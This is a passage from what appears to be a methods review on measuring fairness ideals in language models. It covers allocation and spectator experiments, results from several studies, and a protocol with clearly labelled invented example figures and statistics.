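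The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna let the models choose from a list of four or five complete allocations, mostly the ones that people had proposed most often. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal allocation more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five cases, and Claude picked it more than 70 per cent of the time in all but one. In two cases where equality was that allocation's only advantage, both models picked it more than 80 per cent of the time. Gemini and Llama almost never picked it, and Gemini usually chose the one with the highest total.

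The models' written explanations suggest why the allocations they composed differed from the ones they chose. The models tended to give each object in turn to someone who valued it highly, a procedure that produces high totals and sometimes avoids envy but rarely leads to equality. They also made mistakes when comparing values. When Hosseini and Khanna told them to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o succeeded in about 17 per cent of its answers and the others did much worse. If a model can't produce an equal allocation when asked, its failure to produce one unprompted is little evidence of its fairness ideal.

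Spectator experiments largely avoid this difficulty because the spectator picks from a short list of divisions, which takes almost no arithmetic. However, the prompt still affects the answers. When Hosseini and Khanna added to the prompt the share of people who had chosen each option, every model's most frequent choice changed. Making the model one of the recipients also changed its allocations, sometimes in its own favour and sometimes against it, while people's answers did not differ significantly between the two roles.

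### Models told to be fair

Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, studied the same kind of problem using tens of thousands of randomly generated cases and no human participants. They told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to allocate objects "fairly", without defining the word, and scored each answer in two ways. The first score is the total value of the allocation as a percentage of the highest possible total. The second measures the envy that remains when each person may set aside one object from another person's bundle before comparing it with their own. This score is 100 per cent if nobody still envies anyone, and 35 per cent if the most envious person values their own bundle at 35 per cent of what remains of the other's.

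| | Total value | Envy score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Standard algorithm | 86% | 100% |

The algorithm in the last row maximises the product of everyone's values, which rules out leaving anyone with almost nothing. Its allocations have a total value 6 to 8 points lower than the models' and satisfy the envy condition every time.

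The conflict between maximizing total value and avoiding envy was sharpest when some people valued every object more highly than others did. Maximizing the total then means giving the objects to those people, even if others get nothing. As Cookson and colleagues made these differences larger, the models' scores for avoiding envy fell quickly while their totals stayed high. The models did better on 4,835 real cases from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods, where each person has 1,000 points to spread over the objects. When there were as many objects as people, the models also tended to give each person one, even if this lowered the total somewhat.

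Cookson and colleagues found that changing the story in the prompt from people and objects to siblings and heirlooms, or to teams and machines, made little difference. Changing the layout of the numbers had a slightly larger effect. Listing everyone's values object by object, instead of person by person, raised the total for Claude and Gemini. The article gives conflicting accounts of whether this layout also made those two models fairer, with the introduction reporting a small improvement and the results section a decline. The researchers suggest that the highest value is easier to find when all the values for an object are on one line. They had told the models to answer without any reasoning, which probably favoured such shortcuts.

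In the third variation, the researchers gave the models a mathematical definition of the envy condition. Envy scores rose overall but still fell as the differences between people grew. When the researchers removed all mention of fairness and allocation and presented the same condition as a pure puzzle, scores stayed steady for GPT-4o and Gemini, while Claude continued to favour the total. The mathematics was the same in both versions, so at least for GPT-4o and Gemini, part of the earlier result came from associations with dividing goods fairly. A prompt that asks a spectator for a "fair" division may bring in similar associations.

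### What newer models do

Cookson and colleagues expected the patterns that all three models shared to persist in later models, because developers train models on much of the same text. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a different task. They cast a model as one of four pirates dividing ten items, told it what each item was worth to it, and showed it its share. In some prompts, they asked whether the share was acceptable. In others, they asked whether the model wanted to swap with another pirate, and they counted a refusal as accepting the share.

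Han and colleagues matched each simulated participant with one of 150 people who had answered ten such questions, giving 1,500 answers per model (1,498 for GPT-5.6-Terra). GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the main comparison, gave the same answer as its human counterpart in 60.9 per cent of cases. Phi-4, a much smaller model, did so in 67.4 per cent, and neither size nor reasoning ability reliably improved the match. Models and people agreed most when the share was obviously large or obviously small, which is also when people agreed most with one another.

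Most of the models were less likely than people to accept a share. In the questions Han and colleagues used to compare the two wordings, people found 73 per cent of shares acceptable, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 30 per cent. When asked about swapping, people kept their share 31 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 26 per cent. Like people, the models accepted envy-free allocations most readily, but most of them distinguished much more sharply between these and all other allocations.

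This appears to conflict with the earlier finding that models sacrifice envy-freeness for a higher total. The difference may be due to the task, since it is easier to judge whether a finished allocation causes envy than to construct one that doesn't. The models' swaps still favoured efficiency. When both pirates could gain, every model swapped in more than 80 per cent of cases, while people did so in fewer than half. A substantial fraction of people made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most models never did.

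Han and colleagues also examined the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering, using another model to label the main criterion in each answer. When a pirate could see only its own share, the usual test was whether it had received at least a quarter of the total value. When the models were shown everyone's shares and how the others valued them, and were asked whether the pirate's share was acceptable, they mostly looked for envy. When asked about a swap, they mostly considered what they would gain. Changing the characters to siblings or refugees, or the treasure to disaster relief, had only scattered effects. The wording of the question could therefore change which fairness criterion a model applied, even when the allocation was the same.

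Training on human answers did not remove the mismatch. Phi-4 improved on the questions about acceptable shares mainly by repeating the most common human answer, and Gemma 3 became much less accurate on the questions about swaps. Han and colleagues attribute these results to the small amount of human data. They note that their criteria leave out need, merit and past disadvantage, and they suggest testing impartial observers next.

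### Why these preferences do not identify a fairness ideal

In all of these experiments, nobody has worked for the objects, won them in a lottery or owned them before. Egalitarians and meritocrats therefore have no reason to disagree, and the libertarian ideal can't be applied because there are no initial earnings to respect. The values that people put on the objects can't replace the missing information, because someone who values a necklace at 50 has not done better work than someone who values it at 45.

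The models' apparent preferences are weak evidence of which fairness ideal they would apply to the two workers with 6 dollars. If money is the only good, the worker with less will always prefer the larger amount. A model that always avoids envy therefore has to split the money equally, whether the workers' earnings differed because of luck or performance, and it looks egalitarian. But another model might avoid envy when dividing treasure that nobody has earned and drop the requirement once it learns that worker A did more work, which would make it a meritocrat. Answers to the pirate questions would not distinguish these two models.

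A preference for the highest total is just as ambiguous. Every division of the 6 dollars adds up to 6, so a model that maximises total money has no reason to choose one over another. If transfers destroy money, it leaves everything with A, which is also the libertarian choice. A model that maximises total well-being might split the money equally when transfers are free, on the assumption that an extra dollar matters more to someone with nothing. This choice would look egalitarian even though the model places no value on equality itself.

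Adding differences in ability between recipients does not necessarily reveal which fairness ideal a model applies. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), a model assigns a series of tasks to other agents and can see their scores on a general test at the start. Giving more tasks to the agents with the best results raises the overall return but increases inequality. Since the best performer is also the most productive choice, a model that rewards merit and one that maximises output would often choose the same agent. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need cases in which the high earner's advantage came from chance.

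### Choosing between societies

*Fairness Behind the Veil*, a small 2025 study by Dong, Ma and colleagues, asked four open-source models to choose a society before learning whether they would be rich or poor in it, as in Rawls's original position. The two incomes were 100,000 and 10,000 dollars in society A, 60,000 and 30,000 in B, and 50,000 and 35,000 in C, while everyone in D received 40,000. If both positions are equally likely, the average income falls as the societies become more equal, from 55,000 in A to 40,000 in D. All the models avoided A, and Phi-4 consistently chose D.

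A second survey combined each society with low, moderate or high social mobility, defined as the chance of moving from the low-income group to the high-income one. Each model made 100 choices. Adding up the three levels of mobility gives:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33 | 7 | 30 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 | 6 | 32 | 46 | 16 |
| Phi-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen 3 | 16 | 14 | 26 | 44 |

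DeepSeek-R1 had avoided A, but chose it in a third of its answers when it came with moderate or high mobility. This could mean that the model tolerates inequality when poor people have a chance to rise. A meritocrat would also want to know whether they rise by work or by luck, but the survey did not include that information.

The choices of society D cast doubt on the whole experiment. Everyone in D earns the same, so moving between income groups changes nothing. Yet of the 190 choices of D, 145 were for the version with high mobility, 45 for moderate and none for low. Phi-4 chose the high-mobility version all 100 times. The models may have chosen high mobility because it sounded attractive, without working out what it meant for anyone's income.

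Dong and colleagues then told the models where they were starting and let them move to another society. Of 782 valid choices, 43 were for the equal society and 517 were for C, which now had high mobility. In every version, the models had a stake because they were choosing as prospective residents. Someone who chooses an equal society from behind the veil may think it fair, or may only want to avoid the risk of ending up poor. A spectator does not face that risk because they will be in neither worker's position. The study had no human comparison group.

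### Claimants whose hardship has different causes

Among studies that report results from models, *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) comes closest to testing the contrast between luck and responsibility. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on real crowdfunding campaigns, and added names that suggested different races and genders. In one rent appeal, the claimant has lost most of their income because they no longer have a working car. Lukk wrote five versions of the middle paragraph. One doesn't explain the loss of the car, one mentions an accident, and one says the claimant put off repairs until the engine failed. The other two say the claimant crashed after drinking, and one of them adds that the claimant has since started counselling.

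Lukk gave such appeals to 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. The models rated appeals one at a time, ranked them in groups and divided $10,000 among the claimants in each group. The division task included 240 groups per model in which each of the five appeals had a different cause. In half of these groups the appeals differed only in cause, and in the other half the stories also differed.

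An equal division would have given each of the five claimants 2,000 dollars. On average, the models gave claimants whose problem had an external cause, such as an accident or a layoff, 469 dollars more than those whose own choices had caused it. The second group received 691 dollars more than claimants whose problem had a stigmatised cause, such as drink-driving. Among the stigmatised claimants, those who had taken steps to change received 795 dollars more than those who had not, although this estimate is less precise, with a 95 per cent interval from 355 to 1,234 dollars. These differences were in the same direction across models and tasks. Larger models generally distinguished more strongly by cause than the smallest ones.

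When the appeals differed only in a name that signalled race or gender, the median model split the money equally every time, compared with 3 per cent of groups when only the cause differed. The prompt's example of a valid answer was unequal, with amounts from 3,000 dollars down to 1,000, but this evidently did not prevent equal splits when only the names differed.

The models were also less likely to treat claimants equally when the comparison was less obvious. When Lukk gave the claimants different stories as well as different names, the median model split equally in only 2 per cent of the race comparisons and 28 per cent of the gender comparisons. The average gap between white and non-white claimants rose from 36 to 121 dollars, still far smaller than the gaps by cause. The models may have recognised the comparisons where only the names differed as tests for discrimination, or those comparisons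 may have resembled examples from their training. Lukk also considers the more charitable explanation that the models split equally because equal shares are correct when only the names differ, but that principle should apply just as well when the comparison is harder to spot.

The results by cause fit Konow's accountability principle and are harder to reconcile with giving everyone the same amount whatever the cause. They could not have shown whether a model applies a libertarian ideal, because the 10,000 dollars belonged to none of the claimants.

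The cause of a hardship can also change what the money is likely to achieve. A donor might expect a claimant in counselling to keep up with the rent afterwards, and fear that another claimant will soon be in trouble again. That donor would favour the first even if both were equally deserving. The cause itself is sometimes unclear. In the car example, the claimant with the external cause reports an accident but doesn't say who was at fault. Such considerations are much less likely to arise when the inequality between two workers comes from a lottery prize or a difference in output.

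Lukk's prompts asked models to divide money by "funding priority", and the results depended on how that phrase was defined. On a smaller set of groups, where the claimants' stories also differed, the median gap between claimants with external and self-inflicted causes was $165. It rose to $280 when priority was defined as who would benefit most, and to $381 when it was defined as who was most deserving. Under those definitions, the advantage for claimants who had taken steps to change rose from $100 to $433 and $467, respectively. The models' positions relative to one another changed less than the amounts did. Lukk also asked for numbers without explanations and switched off or limited the models' reasoning where possible, so the figures describe fast answers.

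Lukk scored the models against a pattern from surveys on welfare, in which people, like the models, tend to favour those who are not to blame for their situation. Lukk did not ask people to divide the 10,000 dollars among the same claimants, and the surveys do not show whether people would have distinguished between them more or less than the models did.

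## Running the experiment on a language model

To collect a model's choices about how to divide the 6 dollars between the two workers, a researcher needs three versions of one prompt and about 200 runs of each. The hard parts are keeping the versions comparable and working out what the percentages describe.

### Three versions of one prompt

The following text is a shortened adaptation of the instructions that Almås and colleagues gave their spectators:

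> Imagine two people, worker A and worker B, who have done the same short online task. Each received 2 dollars for taking part. They learned only afterwards that one of them would get another 6 dollars. **[Treatment sentence.]** Neither worker knows the outcome. You can leave the 6 dollars with worker A, or move some or all of it to worker B. Which division do you choose? Reply with one letter.

| Treatment | Treatment sentence |
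|---|---|
| Luck | A lottery decided who got the 6 dollars, and worker A won. |
| Merit | Performance on the task decided who got the 6 dollars, and worker A did better. |
| Efficiency | A lottery decided who got the 6 dollars, and worker A won. Each dollar you give worker B takes 2 dollars from worker A. |

The prompt then lists the possible divisions, seven in Luck and Merit and four in Efficiency. The shorter list is a second difference between Luck and Efficiency. To check whether the number of options matters, a researcher can also run Luck with four, such as (6, 0), (4, 2), (3, 3) and (0, 6). The prompt also avoids the word "fair" and its associations.

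Changing a single sentence in a prompt can alter what a model assumes about facts the prompt leaves out. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model that read that a product cost 8 dollars instead of 5 also assumed that competitors had raised their prices. Similarly, a model might imagine a longer or harder task when it reads about performance than when it reads about a lottery. Every version of the sample prompt therefore describes the task as short.

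Adding facts to prevent such guesses can change the result. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) had 43 models choose between two applicants for a dishwashing job. Introducing a minimum wage raised the hourly pay of the person hired by $1.31 when the prompt gave no typical wage, and by $1.98 when it gave one. A researcher who adds a fact to the spectator prompt should add it to all three versions and check whether the gap between Luck and Merit changes.

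The layout of the options also matters. The original experiment listed leaving the money alone first, under its own heading, and the other divisions under a second heading, which makes leaving the money alone look like the default. Horton and colleagues tested how models respond to a default by asking them to divide a road safety budget and presenting each of four divisions in turn as the current one. All five models they tested tended to favour the current division, GPT-4o the least. In the spectator task, a model with this tendency would leave the money alone and so look libertarian. A plain list without headings partly avoids this problem, but the original layout is better for a direct comparison with the human data.

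### Collecting and recording the answers

Each run needs a new conversation. Researchers should send the prompts through the provider's programming interface, because a chat website may add a user's custom instructions or memories of earlier conversations. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, also warns about software that stores a model's answer and returns it when the prompt is repeated. The model would then appear perfectly consistent across runs even though it had answered only once.

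Models can favour an option because of its position or label, so the protocol should balance both. One simple scheme varies three features:

- the list runs from the most unequal division to the least, or in reverse
- worker A or worker B starts with the money
- letters or numbers mark the options

Together these make eight layouts, and running each one 25 times gives 200 runs per treatment. The researcher records how much money the worker who started with the 6 dollars keeps, whichever label that worker had.

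The researcher should fix the rule for reading answers before the first run. A workable rule accepts an answer that names exactly one option or states one of the listed divisions in words. Everything else counts as a refusal or as unclear, and the researcher reports both numbers for each treatment. Asking again until the model complies would hide the refusals, and dropping them assumes that the model would have answered those runs like the others. It is safer to calculate the range of possible shares. If 10 of 200 Merit runs are refusals, the egalitarian share could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the share of equal splits among all 200 runs.

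| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and dates | Providers can change a model without changing its name |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) | It can give the model a role or a set of values |
| Temperature | It changes how often the less likely answers appear |
| Reasoning setting | A model that reasons before answering may choose differently from one that answers at once |
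| Every prompt and unedited answer | Other researchers can apply a different reading rule |

At a temperature of zero, where the provider allows it, the model picks its most probable continuation almost every time, though Lin notes that small numerical differences and unannounced updates can still change the output. This setting also hides how close the alternatives were, because a model that splits equally in 55 per cent of runs at an ordinary temperature and one that does so in 95 per cent can both split equally every time at zero. An ordinary temperature is more informative and closer to what most users encounter.

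Runs cost so little that a researcher could try dozens of prompts and publish only the one with the most striking result. Lin recommends registering the prompts, settings and main comparison in advance, and disclosing any abandoned prompts. Horton and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with many variations of the prompt and publishing the code.

Researchers can also choose the number of runs based on the precision they need. With 200 runs, the margin of error for a share is at most about 7 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many runs.

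### An invented example

Suppose a model produces these answers, with no refusals. The figures are invented.

| | Luck | Merit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 180 | 20 |
| More to the lottery winner or better performer | 20 (12 of them everything) | 180 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

The population estimator gives shares of 10 per cent egalitarian (20/200), 80 per cent meritocratic (180/200 − 20/200) and 6 per cent libertarian (12/200). The remaining 4 per cent are the eight partial transfers in the Luck condition.

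| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 10% | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| Meritocratic | 80% | 74.1% to 85.9% |
| Libertarian | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| Other | 4% | 2.0% to 7.7% |

Three of the intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual "estimate plus or minus two standard errors" when a share is close to 0 or 1. For a share p in n runs, with z = 1.96, the limits are:

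[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

If all 200 runs give the same answer, the simple formula gives a margin of error of zero, while Wilson's gives an interval from 98.1 to 100 per cent. Identical answers across runs are common with models. When Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4, in various political roles, to judge price rises after a snowstorm, about half of the combinations of role and price produced the same answer all 100 times.

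The standard error of the meritocratic share, which comes from a subtraction, is:

√( 0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.1 × 0.9/200 ) = 0.03

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.9 percentage points.

At a temperature of zero, the same model would probably look 100 per cent meritocratic, because an equal split is by far its most likely answer in Luck and an unlikely one in Merit. The estimated shares of egalitarians and libertarians would fall to zero, even though the model was the same and only the sampling had changed.

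The type shares also leave out how much more the better performer receives. Suppose the eight partial transfers in Luck all left the winner with 4 dollars, so that the average implemented Gini in Luck is 0.07. The merit effect would then be 0.23, close to the American figure of 0.195, if all 180 unequal divisions in Merit were 4 and 2 dollars, but 0.83 if they were all 6 and 0. A model would be "80 per cent meritocratic" in either case, so a report should also give the full distribution of amounts.

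### What the runs are a sample of

Almås and colleagues estimated type shares for the United States by generalising from about 667 people, whereas the 400 runs in the invented example all come from one model. Lin describes models as neither single participants nor populations of separate individuals, so the usual statistics for either do not automatically apply. Fresh runs of a fixed prompt can count as independent draws from that model's possible answers, but not as independent people. The 80 per cent therefore estimates how the model's probabilities differ between two prompts. With 20,000 runs per treatment, the margin of error for the egalitarian share would fall to about 0.4 points, but the result would still describe one model with one set of prompts.

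The intervals in the example are valid for the average over the eight layouts used. They are too narrow for a claim about how the model answers such questions in general, because runs with the same layout resemble one another. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses a standard correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of runs per layout, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers to the same layout. With 25 runs per layout and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 200 runs contain about as much information as 59 independent ones. The standard error of the egalitarian share rises from 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points. Spreading the same 200 runs over 40 different wordings, with five runs each, lowers the design effect to 1.4 and gives about as much information as 143 independent runs. For general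 claims about a model, it is therefore better to use the available runs on more wordings than on more repetitions.

The simplest way to analyse such data is to calculate one average per wording and base the interval on the spread of those averages. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a strict version of this rule, treating a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. For one of its measurements, treating every row as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

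Claims about language models in general require a sample of models, and each model counts as one observation, however many times it is run. *GYROval* reports that with 11 to 20 models, significance tests meant to produce false positives 5 per cent of the time produce them 8 to 12 per cent of the time. Lin advises that studies with fewer than five models describe their results without generalising beyond the models tested.

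### One noisy meritocrat or several dispositions

The invented figures fit two different accounts of the model. It may apply the meritocratic ideal in every run but depart from it 10 per cent of the time. Or it may settle on an ideal separately in each run (meritocratic in 80 per cent of runs, egalitarian in 10 and libertarian in 6) and follow it exactly. Both accounts predict 180 equal splits in Luck and 20 in Merit. The difference matters to a manager who asks for advice about several employees in one conversation. Under the first account, the model would occasionally make a recommendation that departs from the meritocratic ideal. Under the second, it might apply the egalitarian ideal to every employee in that conversation.

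Asking about two cases in the same conversation can help separate these accounts if the researcher picks the right pair. The table gives the expected number of conversations out of 200, assuming the noisy meritocrat's errors in the two cases are independent.

| Cases and answers | Noisy meritocrat | Mixture of ideals |
|---|---|---|
| Luck and Merit: equal split, then better performer ahead | 162 | 160 |
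| Luck and Merit: equal split in both | 18 | 20 |
| Luck and Merit: winner ahead, then better performer ahead | 18 | 20 |
| Luck and Merit: winner ahead, then equal split | 2 | 0 |
| Two Merit cases: equal split in both | 2 | 20 |
| Two Luck cases: winner ahead in both | 2 | 20 |

One Luck case and one Merit case reveal almost nothing about which ideal a model applies. If the noisy meritocrat splits a lottery prize equally and then strays into an equal split in Merit, it gives the same answers as an egalitarian. Two Merit cases with different tasks and sums are far more useful, because the noisy meritocrat would have to stray twice to look egalitarian. Similarly, with two Luck cases, it would have to stray twice to look libertarian.

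The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but within a conversation they may not be. The first answer becomes part of the text the model continues, which, as Lin points out, creates pressure to stay coherent. A model that gives an equal split by mistake may therefore repeat it. The noisy meritocrat could then produce 20 conversations with two equal splits, just as the mixture would. If the answers are independent, the mixture becomes implausible, but if they match, both accounts remain possible.

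Earlier answers can also lead the model to exaggerate the contrast between luck and merit, as they might have done with the MBA students. Randomising the order helps to detect this, because the first answer in each conversation should match the answers from the single-case runs, and only later answers can differ.

A researcher can measure how much the model's first answer influences its next one by writing the first answer into the conversation as if the model had given it. Half of the conversations would contain an equal split in the first Merit case, and the other half would contain a division that favours the better performer. If the model then splits the second case equally about 10 per cent of the time in both halves, the first answer has no influence. If it does so 60 per cent of the time after an equal split but 5 per cent of the time after an unequal one, the first answer alone makes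 the model more likely to repeat it. This method also produces many conversations that begin with an equal split, which would otherwise occur only once in ten.

The comparison with people has a deeper limit, because a person brings a fairness ideal to the experiment that shapes both answers. Fresh runs of an identical prompt all start from the same model and text, so the probabilities for the first answer are the same in each. Runs differ only in the words the software randomly draws, including any reasoning before the answer. In an "egalitarian run", the early draws led to an egalitarian answer and the later text followed from it. This makes the mixture of ideals and the pressure to stay consistent hard to separate, even in principle.

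Differences that exist before the first answer must come from the prompt, and a researcher can look for them by running each case in a separate conversation. Horton and colleagues point out that a model remembers nothing between runs, so the same simulated participant can face every version of a question. The researcher can therefore compare Luck and Merit layout by layout. If most of the 20 equal splits in Merit come from two of the eight layouts, those layouts are causing the model to apply a different rule. If each layout produces two or three, chance is a better explanation.

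### Hypothetical and real money

The sample prompt begins with "Imagine" because most experiments with models involve no real workers. Almås and colleagues paid real workers according to the spectators' choices, so a difference between people's choices and a model's could reflect different stakes as well as different fairness ideals.

Evidence from people suggests that stakes matter less than one might expect. *Just Cheap Talk?* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025) compared a survey about hypothetical cases with an experiment in which a spectator's choice might apply to a real person. The cases involved monthly earnings between 500 and 5,700 dollars, much more than 6 dollars. The two methods gave nearly identical results, and the measured preferences were stable over time. Most respondents held positions between the strict ideals, much like the weak meritocrats among the MBA students. Hypothetical questions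 may work well here because spectators have no personal reason to answer differently when the money is real.

The result makes it more reasonable to compare a model's hypothetical choices with people's paid ones, but it is not evidence about models. A person told that two workers are waiting for their money can believe it and feel responsible for them, while a model has only the prompt and may have learned in training that such cases are usually exercises.

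Paying real workers according to a model's choices is straightforward. For 600 runs across the three treatments, a researcher could recruit 400 people to do three short tasks each and pair them separately for each task, which makes 600 pairs. Almås and colleagues formed their 2,001 pairs this way. They measured performance only on the code recognition task, which they used for Merit, and used the sentence tasks for the two lottery treatments. Each run would then decide one pair's pay. Bonuses would cost up to 3,600 dollars, plus participation fees. The researcher could lower that maximum to 360 dollars by recruiting workers for only 60 pairs and carrying out the choice from one run in ten, selected at random. The workers should know that a computer program may decide their pay, and the prompt should state the real chance that a choice will count.

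Paying the workers cannot change the model's answers if the wording of the prompt stays the same. When the prompt includes "two real workers will receive this money", the model assigns the same probabilities to its answers whether the sentence is true or false, because it can't check. Comparing a hypothetical version with a real one therefore measures the effect of describing the stakes as real. Paying the workers does make the description true and bring the procedure closer to the human experiment.

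### Predicting choices in new cases

The label "meritocratic" is useful only if it predicts what the model will do in cases not used to assign it. Preuss and colleagues define a fairness ideal as a rule that links the role of luck, from 0 (performance alone) to 1 (luck alone), to the amount a spectator redistributes. Such a rule implies choices in untested cases, so the researcher can test the label by estimating the model's type from some cases, writing down predictions for others, and only then running them.

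Holding back 50 of the 200 runs is not a sufficient test, because those runs come from the same prompts. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, explain why with an allocation game in which one person shares 20 dollars with another. Suppose people in the game offer between 6 and 9 dollars. A model instructed to pick a random number from 6 to 9 would match these offers, including any that the researcher had held back, but the instruction makes no sense in a game with only 5 dollars. An instruction to be self-interested but fair might match the original offers equally well and still apply in the 5-dollar game, so a different game is needed to tell the two instructions apart.

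The invented example has the same weakness. Its answers also fit a rule that ignores merit and splits the money equally if the prompt mentions a lottery, but otherwise favours whoever has the money. In the Merit prompt, the better performer and the person with the money are always the same worker. In the earlier case with an 8-dollar pot, they are different workers, because worker A did more tasks but earned less than B. A strict meritocrat gives A 6 dollars, an egalitarian 4 and a libertarian 3. The rival rule gives A at most 4, because B has more of the money.

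Suppose that in 100 runs of this case the model gives A 6 dollars 70 times, 4 dollars 20 times and 3 dollars 10 times. These figures are also invented. The type shares from the original prompts predicted 80, 10 and 6 per cent, with the remaining 4 per cent spread over the other amounts. A common way to score such a prediction is to take the probability it gave to each actual choice and calculate the geometric mean:

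0.80^0.70 × 0.10^0.20 × 0.06^0.10 ≈ 0.41

Guessing at random among the nine whole-dollar options would score 0.11, so the type shares predict much better than chance. The rival rule scores poorly because the model gave A more than the rule allows in 70 of the 100 runs.

Studies that use models to predict people's choices show how to do this on a larger scale. Horton and colleagues gave models one of three aims (efficiency, equality or self-interest) and found the mixture of aims that best matched people's choices in six simple games. They then used the same mixture to predict choices in two-stage games, with a mean squared error of 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without an assigned aim. Manning and Horton defined a set of 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 of them at random and had 4,500 people play them. They tested models whose instructions described different depths of strategic reasoning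 and had been fitted to other games months earlier. On average, these models assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as models without such instructions. Because the games were a random sample, the result applies to the whole set.

A researcher studying fairness can build a smaller set in the same way. Combining five sums of money, five gaps in performance, five pay differences and four settings, such as online work, sales bonuses, harvest aid and research grants, gives 500 cases. The researcher can estimate the model's fairness type from a few cases, then test whether it predicts the model's choices in 50 others drawn at random. New sums and settings make it less likely that the model is repeating a published experiment from its training data. The researcher should also score each setting separately, because if the predictions succeed for online work and fail for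 harvest aid, the label "meritocratic" is accurate only for online work.

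## Other explanations for the same choices

A model that leaves all 6 dollars with the lottery winner may treat the winner as the owner of the money, or it may keep any existing arrangement. The population estimator would classify the model as libertarian in either case, but the two kinds of model would advise a manager differently about a pay gap caused by a payroll software error. The other types also have rival explanations, and a researcher can only distinguish between explanations with cases in which they predict different choices.

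### Leaving the money alone

In the standard task, one worker always starts with everything. According to Valasek (2024), in *Default effects in fairness preference elicitation*, this design assumes that spectators whose ideal depends only on how the earnings came about will choose the same final split regardless of the starting one. For example, someone who thinks 3 dollars each is fair after a lottery will choose that division whether the lottery gave one worker 6 dollars or gave both workers 3. Valasek planned to test this on representative samples in the United States and Sweden, with 250 spectators per country for each starting split.

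The prediction failed in *Fairness Preferences, Inequality Acceptance and Default Effects* (Valasek, Vorjohann and Wang, 2024). Spectators left more than 65 per cent less inequality with one starting split than with another, and the difference between countries did not appear. Some of the gap between the American and Norwegian shares of libertarians could therefore reflect how strongly people in each country stick to a starting split.

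Valasek and colleagues conclude that researchers need choices from several starting splits. A simple formula shows why. Suppose a spectator compromises between m, the share that they think fair for worker B, and d, the share that B starts with, and gives the start a weight of w:

y = (1 − w)m + w·d

A single starting split gives one equation with two unknowns: the weight spectators put on the starting split (w) and the share they think is fair for B (m). Suppose spectators give B 25 per cent on average when B starts with nothing and 45 per cent when B starts with half. The chosen share rises by 20 points when the starting share rises by 50, so w is 0.4 and m is about 42 per cent. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that these spectators thought 25 per cent was fair.

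However, the formula can't identify libertarians. Almås and colleagues note that their libertarian would accept any initial distribution of earnings, so m = d for a libertarian. A libertarian would then choose y = d for every initial distribution, and so would a spectator with no view of fairness and a w of 1.

This problem affects how to interpret an experiment with students at elite universities in China and France. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, asked why Chinese spectators in earlier studies had left so much inequality in place, whether it came from luck or merit. They started half of the students from a split of 12 and 0 and the other half from 7 and 5. The Chinese students left the split unchanged more often than the French students in both cases. The Chinese students who did change the split distinguished between luck and merit.

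Belguise and colleagues attribute the pattern to a reluctance to make an active choice that affects other people. A libertarian ideal can explain why students also left a split of 7 and 5 unchanged, although a taste for large inequalities can't. The researchers therefore added cases with mixed signals of merit, such as unequal opportunities, and found that the Chinese students responded to them as much as the French students did. They also found that the reluctance was strongest among students from working-class and farming families and absent among those whose families had closer ties to the private sector. Dropping everyone who left the money alone is less convincing, because it also removes libertarians and any meritocrats who think the better performer deserves everything.

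An equal start can reveal more when the workers performed unequally. Valasek, Vorjohann and Wang (2025), in *A follow-up to default effects in fairness preference elicitation*, wrote three versions of the Merit treatment in which worker A is always the more productive. The pay starts at 6 and 0 dollars in one version and at 3 and 3 in another. In the third, nobody has received anything and the spectator divides 6 dollars. The researchers expect spectators to leave less inequality with the equal start and the undivided pot than with the usual start of 6 and 0.

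The table adds a reluctant meritocrat, who favours the better performer when forced to choose but otherwise leaves the money alone.

| Merit case | Egalitarian | Meritocrat | Libertarian | Reluctant meritocrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A starts with 6, B with 0 | 3 each | more to A | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| Both start with 3 | 3 each | more to A | 3 each | 3 each |
| Undivided 6 dollars | 3 each | more to A | no prediction | more to A |

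A model that moves money to A from an equal start is neither libertarian nor reluctant to redistribute. A model that moves no money from either start could be either. The undivided pot shows how a reluctant model would split the money if it had to choose, but the result doesn't rule out a libertarian ideal, because a libertarian model may also reward performance when there are no earnings to respect.

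Asking spectators to decide before the work begins also removes existing earnings, but it changes more than the starting split. Wang and Valasek (2025), in *Fair Institutions*, found no evidence that spectators were less likely to equalise pay beforehand than afterwards, contrary to their theory. Scandinavians seemed more likely than Americans to equalise pay afterwards, but the study found no such difference beforehand. When spectators decided beforehand, workers also learned of the decision before doing the task. Srinivasan, Wang and Valasek (2025), in *Fair Predistribution*, plan to separate these changes by telling workers the decision only after the task, regardless of when the spectator makes it.

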